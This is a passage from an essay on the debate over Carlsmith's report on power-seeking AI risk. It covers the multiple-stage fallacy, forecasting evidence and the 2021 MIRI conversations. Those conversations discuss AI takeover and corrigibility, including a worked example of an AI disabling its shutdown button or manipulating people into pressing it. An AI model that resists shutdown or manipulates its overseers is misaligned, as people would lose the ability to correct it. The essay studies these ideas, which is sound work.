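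He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to picture one AI, or one group of AIs, and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many people might build one. For example, if 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who imagines a typical developer will probably think things are fine. Lifland's question makes the reader look for whatever would stop all 20, and the developers who come after them, from causing a catastrophe.

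Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought asking about good outcomes in general would make the project too broad, because he would also have to consider misuse of aligned AI, other existential risks and futures that were merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that those subjects were outside the report's scope, but thought one could still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they were ideal. I find this convincing, because a question about stability is no broader than Carlsmith's original one if it's limited to the same kind of catastrophe.

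### Soares's fuller version

Soares developed his point about survival in July 2022, about seven weeks after Yudkowsky published his list. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2022), he complained that people thought he saw catastrophe as "a small and narrow target to hit". He believed instead that most possible futures end in catastrophe and only a narrow path avoids it. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. That figure isn't directly comparable with his 77%, which was for 2070 and covered only the three premises.

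He now gave 16 conditions instead of three, and did not assign a probability to any of them. Some were about the state of the world, such as a leading organisation having enough time to build an aligned system and use it well. Others were technical, including researchers spotting every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest were about the organisations building AI, whose managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones and whose staff would have to avoid leaking the technology.

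Soares saw that he might be making the same mistake he had accused Carlsmith of, but in a way that made survival look unlikely. He conceded that the conditions were correlated, and that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Carlsmith had told him something similar the year before. Soares therefore didn't multiply the conditions' probabilities, and said that the chance of survival was higher than their product would be.

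The 16 conditions on his list mostly illustrate his low opinion of human competence. He thought the bungled response to COVID-19 was a fair guide to how people would handle AI, and he said his confidence would collapse if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. An outsider can argue about this belief, but a reader could easily go through the list without realising how much depends on it.

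A commenter found another gap, which was that Soares had assumed a misaligned AI would defeat humanity but had not listed this as a premise. In Carlsmith's argument it is premise 5, and anyone who doubts it can assign it a lower probability. The 2022 post was much closer to Soares's own thinking than Carlsmith's premises were, but it was harder to check in this respect.

### Where the mismatch came from

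Rohin Shah, who took part in MIRI's dialogues, summarised Carlsmith's report and Soares's comments for the Alignment Newsletter (2021). He identified three disagreements about AI and one about method. Two of those about AI were over when AGI will arrive and whether people will solve alignment in time, and these seemed hard to him to turn into more concrete disagreements with the report. Although Shah was not neutral, since his own estimate was 3–4%, he knew the subject well and was trying to describe both sides.

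The disagreement over timing mattered little, because Carlsmith had invited readers to use their own probability for it. He had written little about timing in the report, so Soares didn't have much to argue against. Soares gave his own reasons and ended with "wanna bet?", and Carlsmith suggested discussing something else.

Alignment is more important, and both men contributed to the confusion. Carlsmith's premise didn't mention the deadline that Soares cared about, and Soares didn't argue for his 95% in detail. He guessed at several reasons why Carlsmith might be more hopeful, answered each in a few lines, and then guessed that Carlsmith was thinking about the subject in a way that seemed foreign to Soares. Carlsmith's simpler explanation was that he was somewhat more optimistic about many things, including how easy alignment is and how well people would correct mistakes, and that these differences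 added up.

Readers of Soares's comments had trouble finding the main reason too. One asked why he was so sure about inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal its training is meant to give it. The reader found the pessimists' picture plausible but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% confident in it. Another replied that the optimists' bigger mistake was about global coordination, not inner alignment. Soares had warned that his comments would be "quick-and-dirty", so it's unfair to treat them as his best case. Still, adding a deadline to Carlsmith's premise wouldn't have explained to these readers why the deadline was almost impossible to meet.

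The remaining disagreement was much easier to trace to a specific premise. Soares thought an AI capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so there would rarely be a warning shot on that scale. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had already been thinking about revising premise 5 for this reason.

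## Does splitting the case into stages make the answer too low?

Carlsmith was considering a change to premise 5. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%. He meant the 40% to apply after a trillion dollars of damage had already occurred, but he may not have allowed enough for what that damage would reveal about the AI.

Soares worried that people make this kind of mistake throughout a staged estimate, nearly always in the same direction. If so, a long enough argument will make almost anything look unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky wrote that he used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking a stranger is more likely to be a librarian with a cat than a librarian. Yudkowsky thought that listing many steps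 was a persuasive trick because people who know about the conjunction fallacy learn to distrust detailed stories, and anyone can turn an event into a detailed story by listing enough steps.

### The three errors

Yudkowsky objects to how people choose the stages and their probabilities, which is a claim about psychology. Nobody in this dispute questions the multiplication itself.

One error is failing to condition fully on the earlier stages, so that people give a later stage the probability it seems to have today rather than the one it would have if every earlier stage had already happened. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know to condition on the earlier stages adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than actually being surprised.

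An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a long-shot candidate has to pass six stages to win a nomination. There is a 5% chance that he is an exceptional campaigner, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 95% chance that he is an ordinary one, who would pass each with 40% probability. Before the race, his chance at any one stage looks like 42.5%, and six of those multiplied together give 0.6%. The correct answer is about five times higher:

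(0.05 × 0.9⁶) + (0.95 × 0.4⁶) ≈ 3%

The difference arises because each success is evidence that he is exceptional. After he passes four stages, the chance that he is exceptional has risen from 5% to 57%, and his chance of passing the last two is 53%. A forecaster could therefore be right to give him 3% at the start and make him the favourite later.

Another error is ignoring alternative routes to the outcome. The product is the chance that every listed stage happens. If the outcome can happen without one of those stages, its probability is higher than the product, however carefully the forecaster chose the numbers.

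The remaining error is giving every stage a middling probability. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%, and someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to go much above 80%. People who already doubt the conclusion will also be tempted to add stages. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no evidence that this happens often, and was much more worried about flimsy models making people overconfident. Another replied that a tiny final probability is itself overconfident. The estimate for each stage sounds cautious, but together the estimates imply near certainty that the event won't happen.

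### What went wrong with the Trump forecast

By late March 2016, with two of Silver's six stages left, Trump was the clear favourite in betting markets. Yudkowsky calculated that their odds implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. He asked readers to imagine how overconfident those two figures would have sounded without a market behind them. He guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won most of the early contests.

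Silver raised his forecast from 2% to about 5% within a month, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and to 12% or 13% by early January, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Voting hadn't started by then, so at least four of the six stages were still to come. Four even chances multiply to about 6%, so Silver must have thought Trump's chances in the later stages were better than even. This fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis, since Silver raised his estimates for later stages after seeing Trump succeed, but hadn't done so when he only imagined that success.

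Yudkowsky didn't think at the time that alternative routes had mattered much in this case. A later reference article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth, so Silver had included a stage that Trump could skip. Leaving it out would have raised the forecast from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Silver instead thought his biggest mistake was not using a statistical model, Morris reports. He had turned his "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. He also had little data for a model, because the present nomination system dates only from 1972. A rival forecaster, writing in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, thought Silver's website had committed early to a wrong theory, and stressed keeping biases out of an analysis.

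If Silver simply underestimated Trump's chances, he could have reached 2% without using stages. The forecast shows that splitting a question into stages doesn't prevent a bad answer, but it isn't good evidence that the stages caused the error.

### Soares's arithmetic

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applied the charge to Carlsmith's report. He argued that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every stage will end up with a probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of stages. Six stages push the answer towards 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three push it towards 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two and close to their geometric mean:

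√(1/64 × 1/8) ≈ 4.4%

Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He thought the version about safety had the opposite bias, because it gives several alternative routes to a good outcome. Answers near 50% at each stage push the chance of safety towards 63 in 64 with six stages and 7 in 8 with three.

The geometric mean is probably a coincidence. Someone who gave every stage about 50% would get about 1.6% from the six-premise version and 12.5% from the three-premise one, whereas Carlsmith got about 5% from both. His average probability per premise (again a geometric mean) was 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one, so he wasn't answering 50% out of habit. This means only that Soares's formula doesn't explain where the 5% came from. It doesn't show that 5% is right, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions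 agree.

Soares also tested this on himself, guessing that his own probabilities for the six premises would multiply to less than the 77% he got from three. They came to 69%. He had put two of the six premises at 100%, so he had added only one uncertain premise. He gave that premise 90%, which accounts for the whole difference.

He concluded that he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy either, and that his real probability was higher than both figures. This was an honest but very small test. He chose numbers off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, and giving the extra stage 95% instead of 90% would have halved the difference.

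The effect was also small compared with Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Scaling Carlsmith's 5% up by the same proportion gives 5.6%. Scaling the odds instead, which accounts for Soares having had less room to go up, gives about 7%. The bias could be larger for someone whose probabilities are further from 100%, as Carlsmith's were, but nothing in this test suggests it could turn 77% into 5%.

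To avoid the fallacy, Soares advised that the probabilities should become so extreme in later stages that splitting the claim further would hardly lower the total. The future usually surprises people, so if the first one or two stages someone predicted come true, that person probably understood something, and the remaining stages deserve more trust.

Carlsmith agreed, and applied this even to his own absurd prediction about a lottery win followed by lightning and a shark. If you did win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should start taking whoever made the prediction very seriously.

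### How many stages the case really has

Carlsmith's main reply was that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness". Some conclusions do depend on many separate conditions, and a good formulation of the argument includes all of them without adding more. He thought finding that formulation took judgement about each argument, so a general warning against using many stages wouldn't help much.

If one factor affects several stages, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise. In Trump's case, he would ask how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, and also allow for him winning without being one. In the example of the invented candidate above, once the forecaster has separated the exceptional campaigner from the ordinary one, multiplying the stage probabilities within each case doesn't make the answer too low.

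The equivalent for AI is harder to find. Besides the speed of AI progress and society's competence, Carlsmith suggested "Eliezer is right about stuff". But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. He thought these questions were linked mainly because anyone who turned out to be right about one would be more believable on the others.

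Carlsmith also defended the three-premise version. He thought any version of the argument needs three separate claims: that AI will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. The charge of padding is unconvincing with only three stages, and Carlsmith still got 5% from them. Soares could still say that 20% was much too low for the last premise, but that would be a disagreement about AI or about how well Carlsmith had imagined the earlier premises being true.

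Soares still thought that Carlsmith's way of dividing up survival would make survival look far too likely, unless Carlsmith was very good at pushing his later probabilities to extremes. Soares saw no sign of that in the report.

### Kaufman's defence

After Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", Jeff Kaufman answered the accusations one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. To show that his probabilities were conditional, he pointed out that his figure for his cryonics company failing was the chance of it going out of business without society collapsing first. He had also thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, since people who had reached that stage would almost certainly have cheap, powerful computers.

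Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having already happened, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained how Kaufman could have conditioned each probability on the earlier steps and still not adjusted it enough. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful, which would also make scientists more likely to develop the technology for revival. With about 30 probabilities to estimate, Kaufman could hardly have thought through every such connection.

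He didn't think he had missed any important alternative routes. The most obvious was reviving the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain, and he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He admitted that his first version had a problem with middling probabilities, because it had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for some unlisted reason. He later cut most of these, along with steps he thought were very likely to succeed, but Yudkowsky still considered the model a trick.

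Kaufman also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman thought two examples were too few to condemn a method, and he offered one where it works, the conversion funnel. A business estimates what share of people who see an advertisement will click on it, what share of those will open an account, and what share of those will pay, then multiplies the three shares. Kaufman said such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final share directly.

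Funnels show that multiplying along a chain isn't misleading in itself. But a business can watch thousands of people reach the payment page and count how many pay, so it doesn't have to imagine that the earlier stages have been passed, which is the hardest part of the problem. Carlsmith had to estimate what would happen after AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, and that has never happened.

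A more relevant comment came from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, in the discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page. The participant recalled that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages "all the time" and still made accurate predictions. Those questions, like Carlsmith's, were about one-off events. But this is only one person's memory, and those forecasters might have done even better without the stages.

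Another commenter complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" could mean either that breaking an event into stages is a mistake or that people often make particular mistakes when they do so. Kaufman's critics could use the name without showing which mistake he had made, and he had a good answer to most of the specific charges.

### Evidence from reviewers and superforecasters

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post by someone using the name AronT, argues that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low. AronT was 75% confident that the post's claims, including this one, were largely correct. The post compared the probabilities that published reviews of Carlsmith's report gave to its six premises. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. If positive and negative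 correlations were equally likely and the pairs were independent, 13 or more positive correlations would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

AronT advised readers to give this test almost no weight. All 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers, so they aren't independent. AronT also divided Soares's figures for groups of premises evenly among the premises in each group, which added a pessimist with high probabilities for every premise to the data.

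Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that any of the reviewers had made a mistake, since the pessimists and the optimists could each have conditioned perfectly. It would matter more to a reader who doesn't know which of them to believe. Suppose someone thinks that either Kokotajlo's six figures or Garfinkel's are correct, with a 50% chance of each. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, so this reader should think catastrophe about 22% likely. But if they take the midpoint between the two men on each premise and multiply, they get only 8%:

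0.535 × 0.85 × 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.625 × 0.865 ≈ 8%

The midpoints are wrong because they ignore what the reader would learn if the early premises turned out to be true. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 52% chance that the first three premises are all true, and Garfinkel's imply a 4% chance. If all three turned out to be true, the reader should be about 94% sure that Kokotajlo was right, and should mostly use his much higher figures for the remaining premises. Carlsmith had this sort of link in mind when he mentioned the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. Such links are difficult to include in a table of six separate numbers. Carlsmith noted that sampling from a range of probabilities for each premise failed to capture some correlations.

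A better test of the fallacy would compare the product of people's probabilities for each premise with an overall probability they had estimated directly. Kokotajlo's overall figure is well above the product of his premises, and he shared Soares's worry about the method. Nine of the other reviewers gave figures for at least five premises, and each total equals the product, allowing for rounding. They seem to have calculated their totals from their premises, so their answers can't be used for this test.

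Good Judgment's superforecasters gave probabilities for each of the six premises and for the argument as a whole. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, multiplying their median probabilities for the premises gives about 0.2%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times as high, as Soares would expect.

But a gap like this can appear even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, a second gives 20% and 20%, and a third gives 90% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 4% and 18%, so the median product is 18%. The median for each premise, however, is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%. Testing for the fallacy would require comparing each superforecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate.

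Carlsmith tried to check this by having the superforecasters read an explanation of the multiple-stage fallacy and say whether their multiplied answer differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. His post includes the question but no summary of the answers. The answers might also understate the problem, because someone who has just calculated a product is likely to have it in mind when giving a "direct" estimate.

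The superforecasters also answered a shorter, two-stage set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's argument but still well below Carlsmith's own 5%. Using fewer stages may have raised their estimate, but the shorter set also allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen and defines the systems differently.

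### Experiments on splitting up a forecast

Surprisingly few studies have tested whether splitting up a question improves human forecasts. niplav (2024), a blogger, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few that compared split-up forecasts with a control group's forecasts of the whole. In one, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another, people did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are harder to think about than the whole, or if making so many judgements is tiring.

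Estimating seasonal sales doesn't require imagining a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, so these results are weak evidence about Carlsmith's method. The warning about unfamiliar parts may be more relevant, since Garfinkel had trouble judging premises 4 and 5 separately.

niplav also ran a small experiment on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It answered 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes became known after its training data ended. For one set of answers, the model gave only a probability. For the other, it listed conditions that were necessary and sufficient for a "yes", gave each a conditional probability and multiplied. The second method scored −0.206 and the first −0.439, on a scale where scores closer to zero are better. niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result.

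The comparison wasn't quite fair, though. The model could write out its reasoning when it listed conditions but not when it gave a direct answer, and any kind of reasoning might have helped. niplav suspected this, and thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would do even better. Also, if most of the answers turned out to be "no", a method that pushes probabilities towards zero would have scored well even if it was biased.

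niplav still thinks that multiplying pushes probabilities too low, but now guesses that the benefit of thinking more carefully outweighs this, for people as well as language models. Testing this on people would be cheap. niplav estimated that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts, some in stages and some not, in under six hours.

### Making survival look impossible

The same mistakes can make survival look too unlikely. Suppose that two dozen things will change between the last AI that people can safely correct and the first one that they can't, and that researchers have to deal with every one of them. Giving each a 95% chance of success seems generous, but the chance of succeeding at all 24 is then

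0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%

If the true chance of success were 90%, someone would have to give each of the 24 stages about 99.6% on average to get that answer, because 0.996²⁴ ≈ 0.9. Few people would be comfortable giving such a high probability 24 times. Their caution would make survival look unlikely, whereas the same caution may have made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's report.

It is easy to make this mistake with Soares's 16 conditions for survival, which is why he refused to multiply them. Yudkowsky's 2022 list could have a similar effect on readers even though it contains no probabilities. If humanity has to overcome each of its 43 points, a 95% chance at each gives only an 11% chance of overcoming them all. A reader who doubts every item could still finish the list feeling that survival is nearly hopeless.

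The items might also have a common solution. Translation software has to handle many things, such as grammar, idioms, names and tone, and one general method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, dealt with most of them together. A sceptic in 2010 who listed two dozen such requirements and multiplied together the chances of meeting each one would have put the chance of success too low. If a single advance in alignment resolved many of the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list, we could infer little about the chance of survival from the number of difficulties.

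A defender of the list has a good answer to part of this. Yudkowsky thinks each of the 43 difficulties is on course to defeat us by itself, so he isn't adding up small risks to get a large one. If even one has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival is at most 10%, and nobody needs to multiply anything. Critics would have to show that he is wrong about the individual difficulties, not just that there are many of them.

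The defender can also use Carlsmith's reply and say that survival really does depend on many separate things. A rocket needs thousands of parts to work, and it isn't a fallacy to worry about all of them. Engineers make each part reliable enough through testing, often after earlier rockets have exploded. The developers of translation software could also release bad versions and improve them. Yudkowsky thinks AI will be different because of the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone, after which nobody can correct a mistake. If people can't practise under the conditions that matter, 99.6% for each requirement may be far too optimistic.

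This is a reason to expect lower probabilities for the individual requirements, but it doesn't show that the requirements are separate. Researchers who can't test a solution properly may still find one that covers ten problems, and if it fails, it may fail on all ten for the same reason. A defender who wants the length of the list to count as extra support would have to argue that overcoming some of the difficulties wouldn't make the others much easier. Yudkowsky, at least, has called multiplying the probabilities "a doomed methodology", so he can't consistently rely on it.

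## What the dialogues and the 2022 list offered instead

To explain why they expected the worst without multiplying probabilities, the pessimists argued with individual researchers in a chatroom in autumn 2021 and published the logs. Yudkowsky's numbered list followed in June 2022. He gave much the same reason for both formats, saying that people who disagree with him get stuck on different points.

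### How the conversations ran

The first conversation took place on 5 September 2021, three days after Soares began commenting on Carlsmith's report. MIRI lists those comments as background reading for the dialogues and calls them a good distillation of its leaders' qualitative views. The comments evidently conveyed those views at least partly, even though they responded to someone else's premises.

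The main participants in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* included Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Richard Ngo, who had just moved to OpenAI. Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly discussed how hard alignment is, while Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly discussed whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden.

They typed to each other on Discord, a chat service. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked for about 90 minutes at a time. Soares moderated, and spectators could comment during breaks. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, and Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's summaries line by line. Bensinger edited and posted the results, according to *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, appeared on MIRI's site in March 2022.

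### Why a conversation might work better

In a preface to the first log, published under Ngo's and Yudkowsky's names, Yudkowsky wrote that "everybody comes in with a different set of sticking points". Years earlier, people had doubted that superintelligence was possible or rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By 2021 most people around Open Philanthropy accepted both but had other objections.

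Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe anything he said in the log as his "main" argument, because he spent a long time on points the other person doubted, whether or not he thought they were important. In 2008, for example, he argued at length about how fast AI would improve beyond the human level because the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him. He said he would have been explaining different things if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, had been running effective altruism.

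Carlsmith gives every reader the same argument in the same order. A reader who already expects companies to build AI that plans learns little from premise 2, while premise 3 has to cover every reason someone might think alignment is easy. In conversation, Yudkowsky could ask how someone expected to align an AI and then look for the step they hadn't realised was hard.

Yudkowsky also thought that vague descriptions made people optimistic. In the log of his conversation with Shah, he imagines someone who wants an AI that "just helps humans". This person answers questions about the AI's power and safety sincerely, but pictures a different system each time. When asked how powerful it is, they imagine it handing over complete recipes for molecular factories, and when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint.

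Assigning a probability to a premise can hide this kind of confusion, as it may have done for Carlsmith and Soares. The best argument for dialogue is probably that it gives people a chance to notice the confusion. But a pessimist's abstractions can be vague too, and Ngo came to think that Yudkowsky's were.

### Can a powerful planner accept correction?

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued longest about whether anyone could build an AI that makes very powerful plans and is still "corrigible", meaning it lets people switch it off or change its goals. Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very difficult, but he expected weaker AIs to be doing most of the work by then, including alignment research.

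Yudkowsky didn't think weaker AIs would be enough. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years before it spread too widely for the world to survive. In that time, someone would have to use AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world. His usual example was building tiny self-replicating machines to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

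Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said he would immediately prioritize that approach if a computer-checkable proof could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only mathematics. For anything more practical, he compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The system might never drive a blue car, but what it learned about driving would work on both.

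Ngo then proposed rewarding an AI for obedience across a large amount of training data. He thought this might make obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but which still shapes much of what they do. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet they use contraception, because they came to want things that used to go along with spreading genes. Ngo replied that this was unsurprising because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas an AI could presumably understand obedience.

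When they met again three days later, Yudkowsky said that perhaps the only way to understand the problem was to try designing an AI with a working shutdown button and watch each design fail. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI scores 100 for finishing its task and 0 if people shut it down first, which they have a 10% chance of doing. Leaving the button alone is worth 90 on average and disabling it is worth 100, so the AI disables it. If its designers raise the score for being shut down to 120, the AI will try to get someone to press the button. If they set it at exactly 100, the AI has no preference between finishing and being shut down, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

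Yudkowsky's problem was that people who followed this sort of reasoning would still propose an agent that didn't use scores. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to the refutation of one design with a more complicated one. He wanted people to recognise a general pattern, and thought this took "homework exercises" that he hadn't managed to devise. He mentioned Richard Feynman's story about physics students who had learned that certain materials polarise reflected light but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight on water. A reader can likewise agree with a premise but fail to apply it.

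Ngo then asked about an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that if the plan involves sending DNA sequences to a laboratory, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends them or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo next proposed a planner that answers questions about hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this idea was coherent and might be "noticeably less dangerous", but said someone could make the planner very dangerous just by describing the real situation to it. Soares added that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference might be only one line of code.

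Ngo's last suggestion was to train an AI so that it spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought the 1% would be fatal if the AI was designing nanotechnology. Ngo had been thinking of systems only somewhat better than humans, and wondered how much of their disagreement was about how capable an AI has to be before it poses this kind of danger.

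### What the exchange brought out

A few days later, Soares tried to restate Yudkowsky's argument by comparing a plan to a laser. A plan that can reach a distant and narrow goal has to correct for whatever gets in its way, as a laser would have to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. The fog stands for people switching the AI off, and the mirrors for people changing its goals. Developers want the plan to overcome every obstacle except those two, and Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

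He guessed that Ngo might accept all of this and disagree only with the next step, that nothing weaker than a laser-like plan can save the world. Systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the GPT language models were doing impressive work without this kind of planning. Soares admitted that GPT had surprised him, but he still predicted that such systems would be unable to destroy the world or save it.

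If Ngo had filled in Carlsmith's questionnaire, he would probably have given a lower probability than Yudkowsky to alignment being hard. In the log, Ngo gave a more useful answer than a number. He accepted much of the case that aligning very capable AI would be hard, but doubted that people would have to face the hardest version of the problem.

Yudkowsky also made his claims more precise in the log. When Ngo summarised him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "lying down and dying". He meant that they weren't on course to be good enough. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to do very difficult tasks "will need" a general search ability, Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary for every possible AI, and that he was describing what people would probably build first. To refute him, a critic would need to find a design without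 the problem and show that someone was likely to build it in time.

Once the conversation had found the disagreement, though, someone could have written it as a premise, such as "No AI weak enough to be safe can end the danger", and Ngo and Yudkowsky could each have given it a probability. The exchange is therefore good evidence that conversation helps people find the right premises, but weaker evidence that premises can't express the pessimists' view.

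Shah did something similar when he summarised the debate as four numbered steps. Yudkowsky corrected some of the wording and objected to Shah calling it his "main argument", since he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. Shah then asked how much Yudkowsky's overall view depended on the argument. Refuting it might change his mind a great deal, or hardly at all if it was one of several independent reasons for pessimism. Shah said that if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, he would just call it the argument in this dialogue, and the summary published in the Alignment Newsletter says "His argument in this dialogue". A reader who thinks Ngo won therefore doesn't know how much less worried to be.

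### Where the conversations fell short

When Yudkowsky reread the first log, he noticed that he often looked evasive. He had come with points to make, Ngo had come with questions, and Yudkowsky's answers sometimes came much later. He thought it might have gone better if each had started by stating a position. Ngo had spent so much time questioning Yudkowsky that he later wrote down his own positive views in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Yudkowsky later told the blogger Scott Alexander, in a follow-up conversation the two published, that he and Ngo had been "very much winging it".

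Ngo's more serious complaint was about "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's term for searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was relying too much on one very general idea, and believed he had done the same years earlier when predicting that AI would rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky began their next conversation by asking about this comparison.

In a later public discussion, Ngo said he had asked for impressive predictions because he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was clear enough to make any. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by using it to produce some valuable object. Ngo replied that how calculus applies to planets is very clearly defined, whereas consequentialism reminded him of George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he thought was too loosely defined to predict much. A successful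 prediction would have given Ngo another reason to trust the idea even if Yudkowsky couldn't explain it fully.

Shah was disappointed that the debate hadn't focused more on whether fairly limited AI could do better alignment research than people, which he considered a major disagreement. He expected AI systems to become better planners gradually and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. The two men had discussed the question at length, but often through examples about theorem-proving and cats catching mice.

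The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a different problem, which was that Christiano found his view hard to explain. This came up when they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from far fewer frames than earlier programs had needed. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, would disprove Christiano's view that progress is usually steady. Christiano accepted that the program might need only a quarter as many frames as its predecessor, but guessed that recent years had already brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. He didn't find another fourfold improvement very surprising, especially in an area where few people worked. He said that explaining his view was "slow going" and that he was inclined to give up, and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano gave too few concrete examples.

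Betting might have helped outsiders judge between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In a September conversation with both men, Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would depart from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano wouldn't agree on terms, because both would forecast from the same trends and each would say the trends supported his own theory.

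He also said in that conversation that he was arguing on other people's terms because they wouldn't argue on his. Much of the discussion was about whether people can learn anything about AI from the history of technologies such as ships and bridges, and he thought they couldn't. So for long stretches of the logs, he answers other people's reasons for optimism rather than giving his own reasons for pessimism. This is useful to readers who share that optimism but may confuse everyone else.

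After the second session with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether the conversations would help, but that trying them seemed better than continuing to say nothing.

### From conversations to a list

Nine months later, he gave nearly the same reason for publishing his list. He wrote that he had "several times failed" to produce a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone. Different readers wanted him to address different points first, and some got angry if he didn't start with theirs. He gave up and published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants", because the alternative was publishing nothing.

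A list partly solves the problem of order, since readers can go straight to whatever they doubt. Yudkowsky suggested that those who knew the basics could skip to Section B. Writing a list also meant he didn't need to have the same argument with each person separately, but he couldn't ask readers what they meant or find out whether they had understood.

The list has 43 items, plus three preliminary points numbered −3 to −1 to keep them separate. He described the items as "different true things that could be said, to contradict various false things" that people believe about surviving AGI. The table roughly summarizes the hope each part is meant to contradict.

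| Part | Items | The hope |
|---|---|---|
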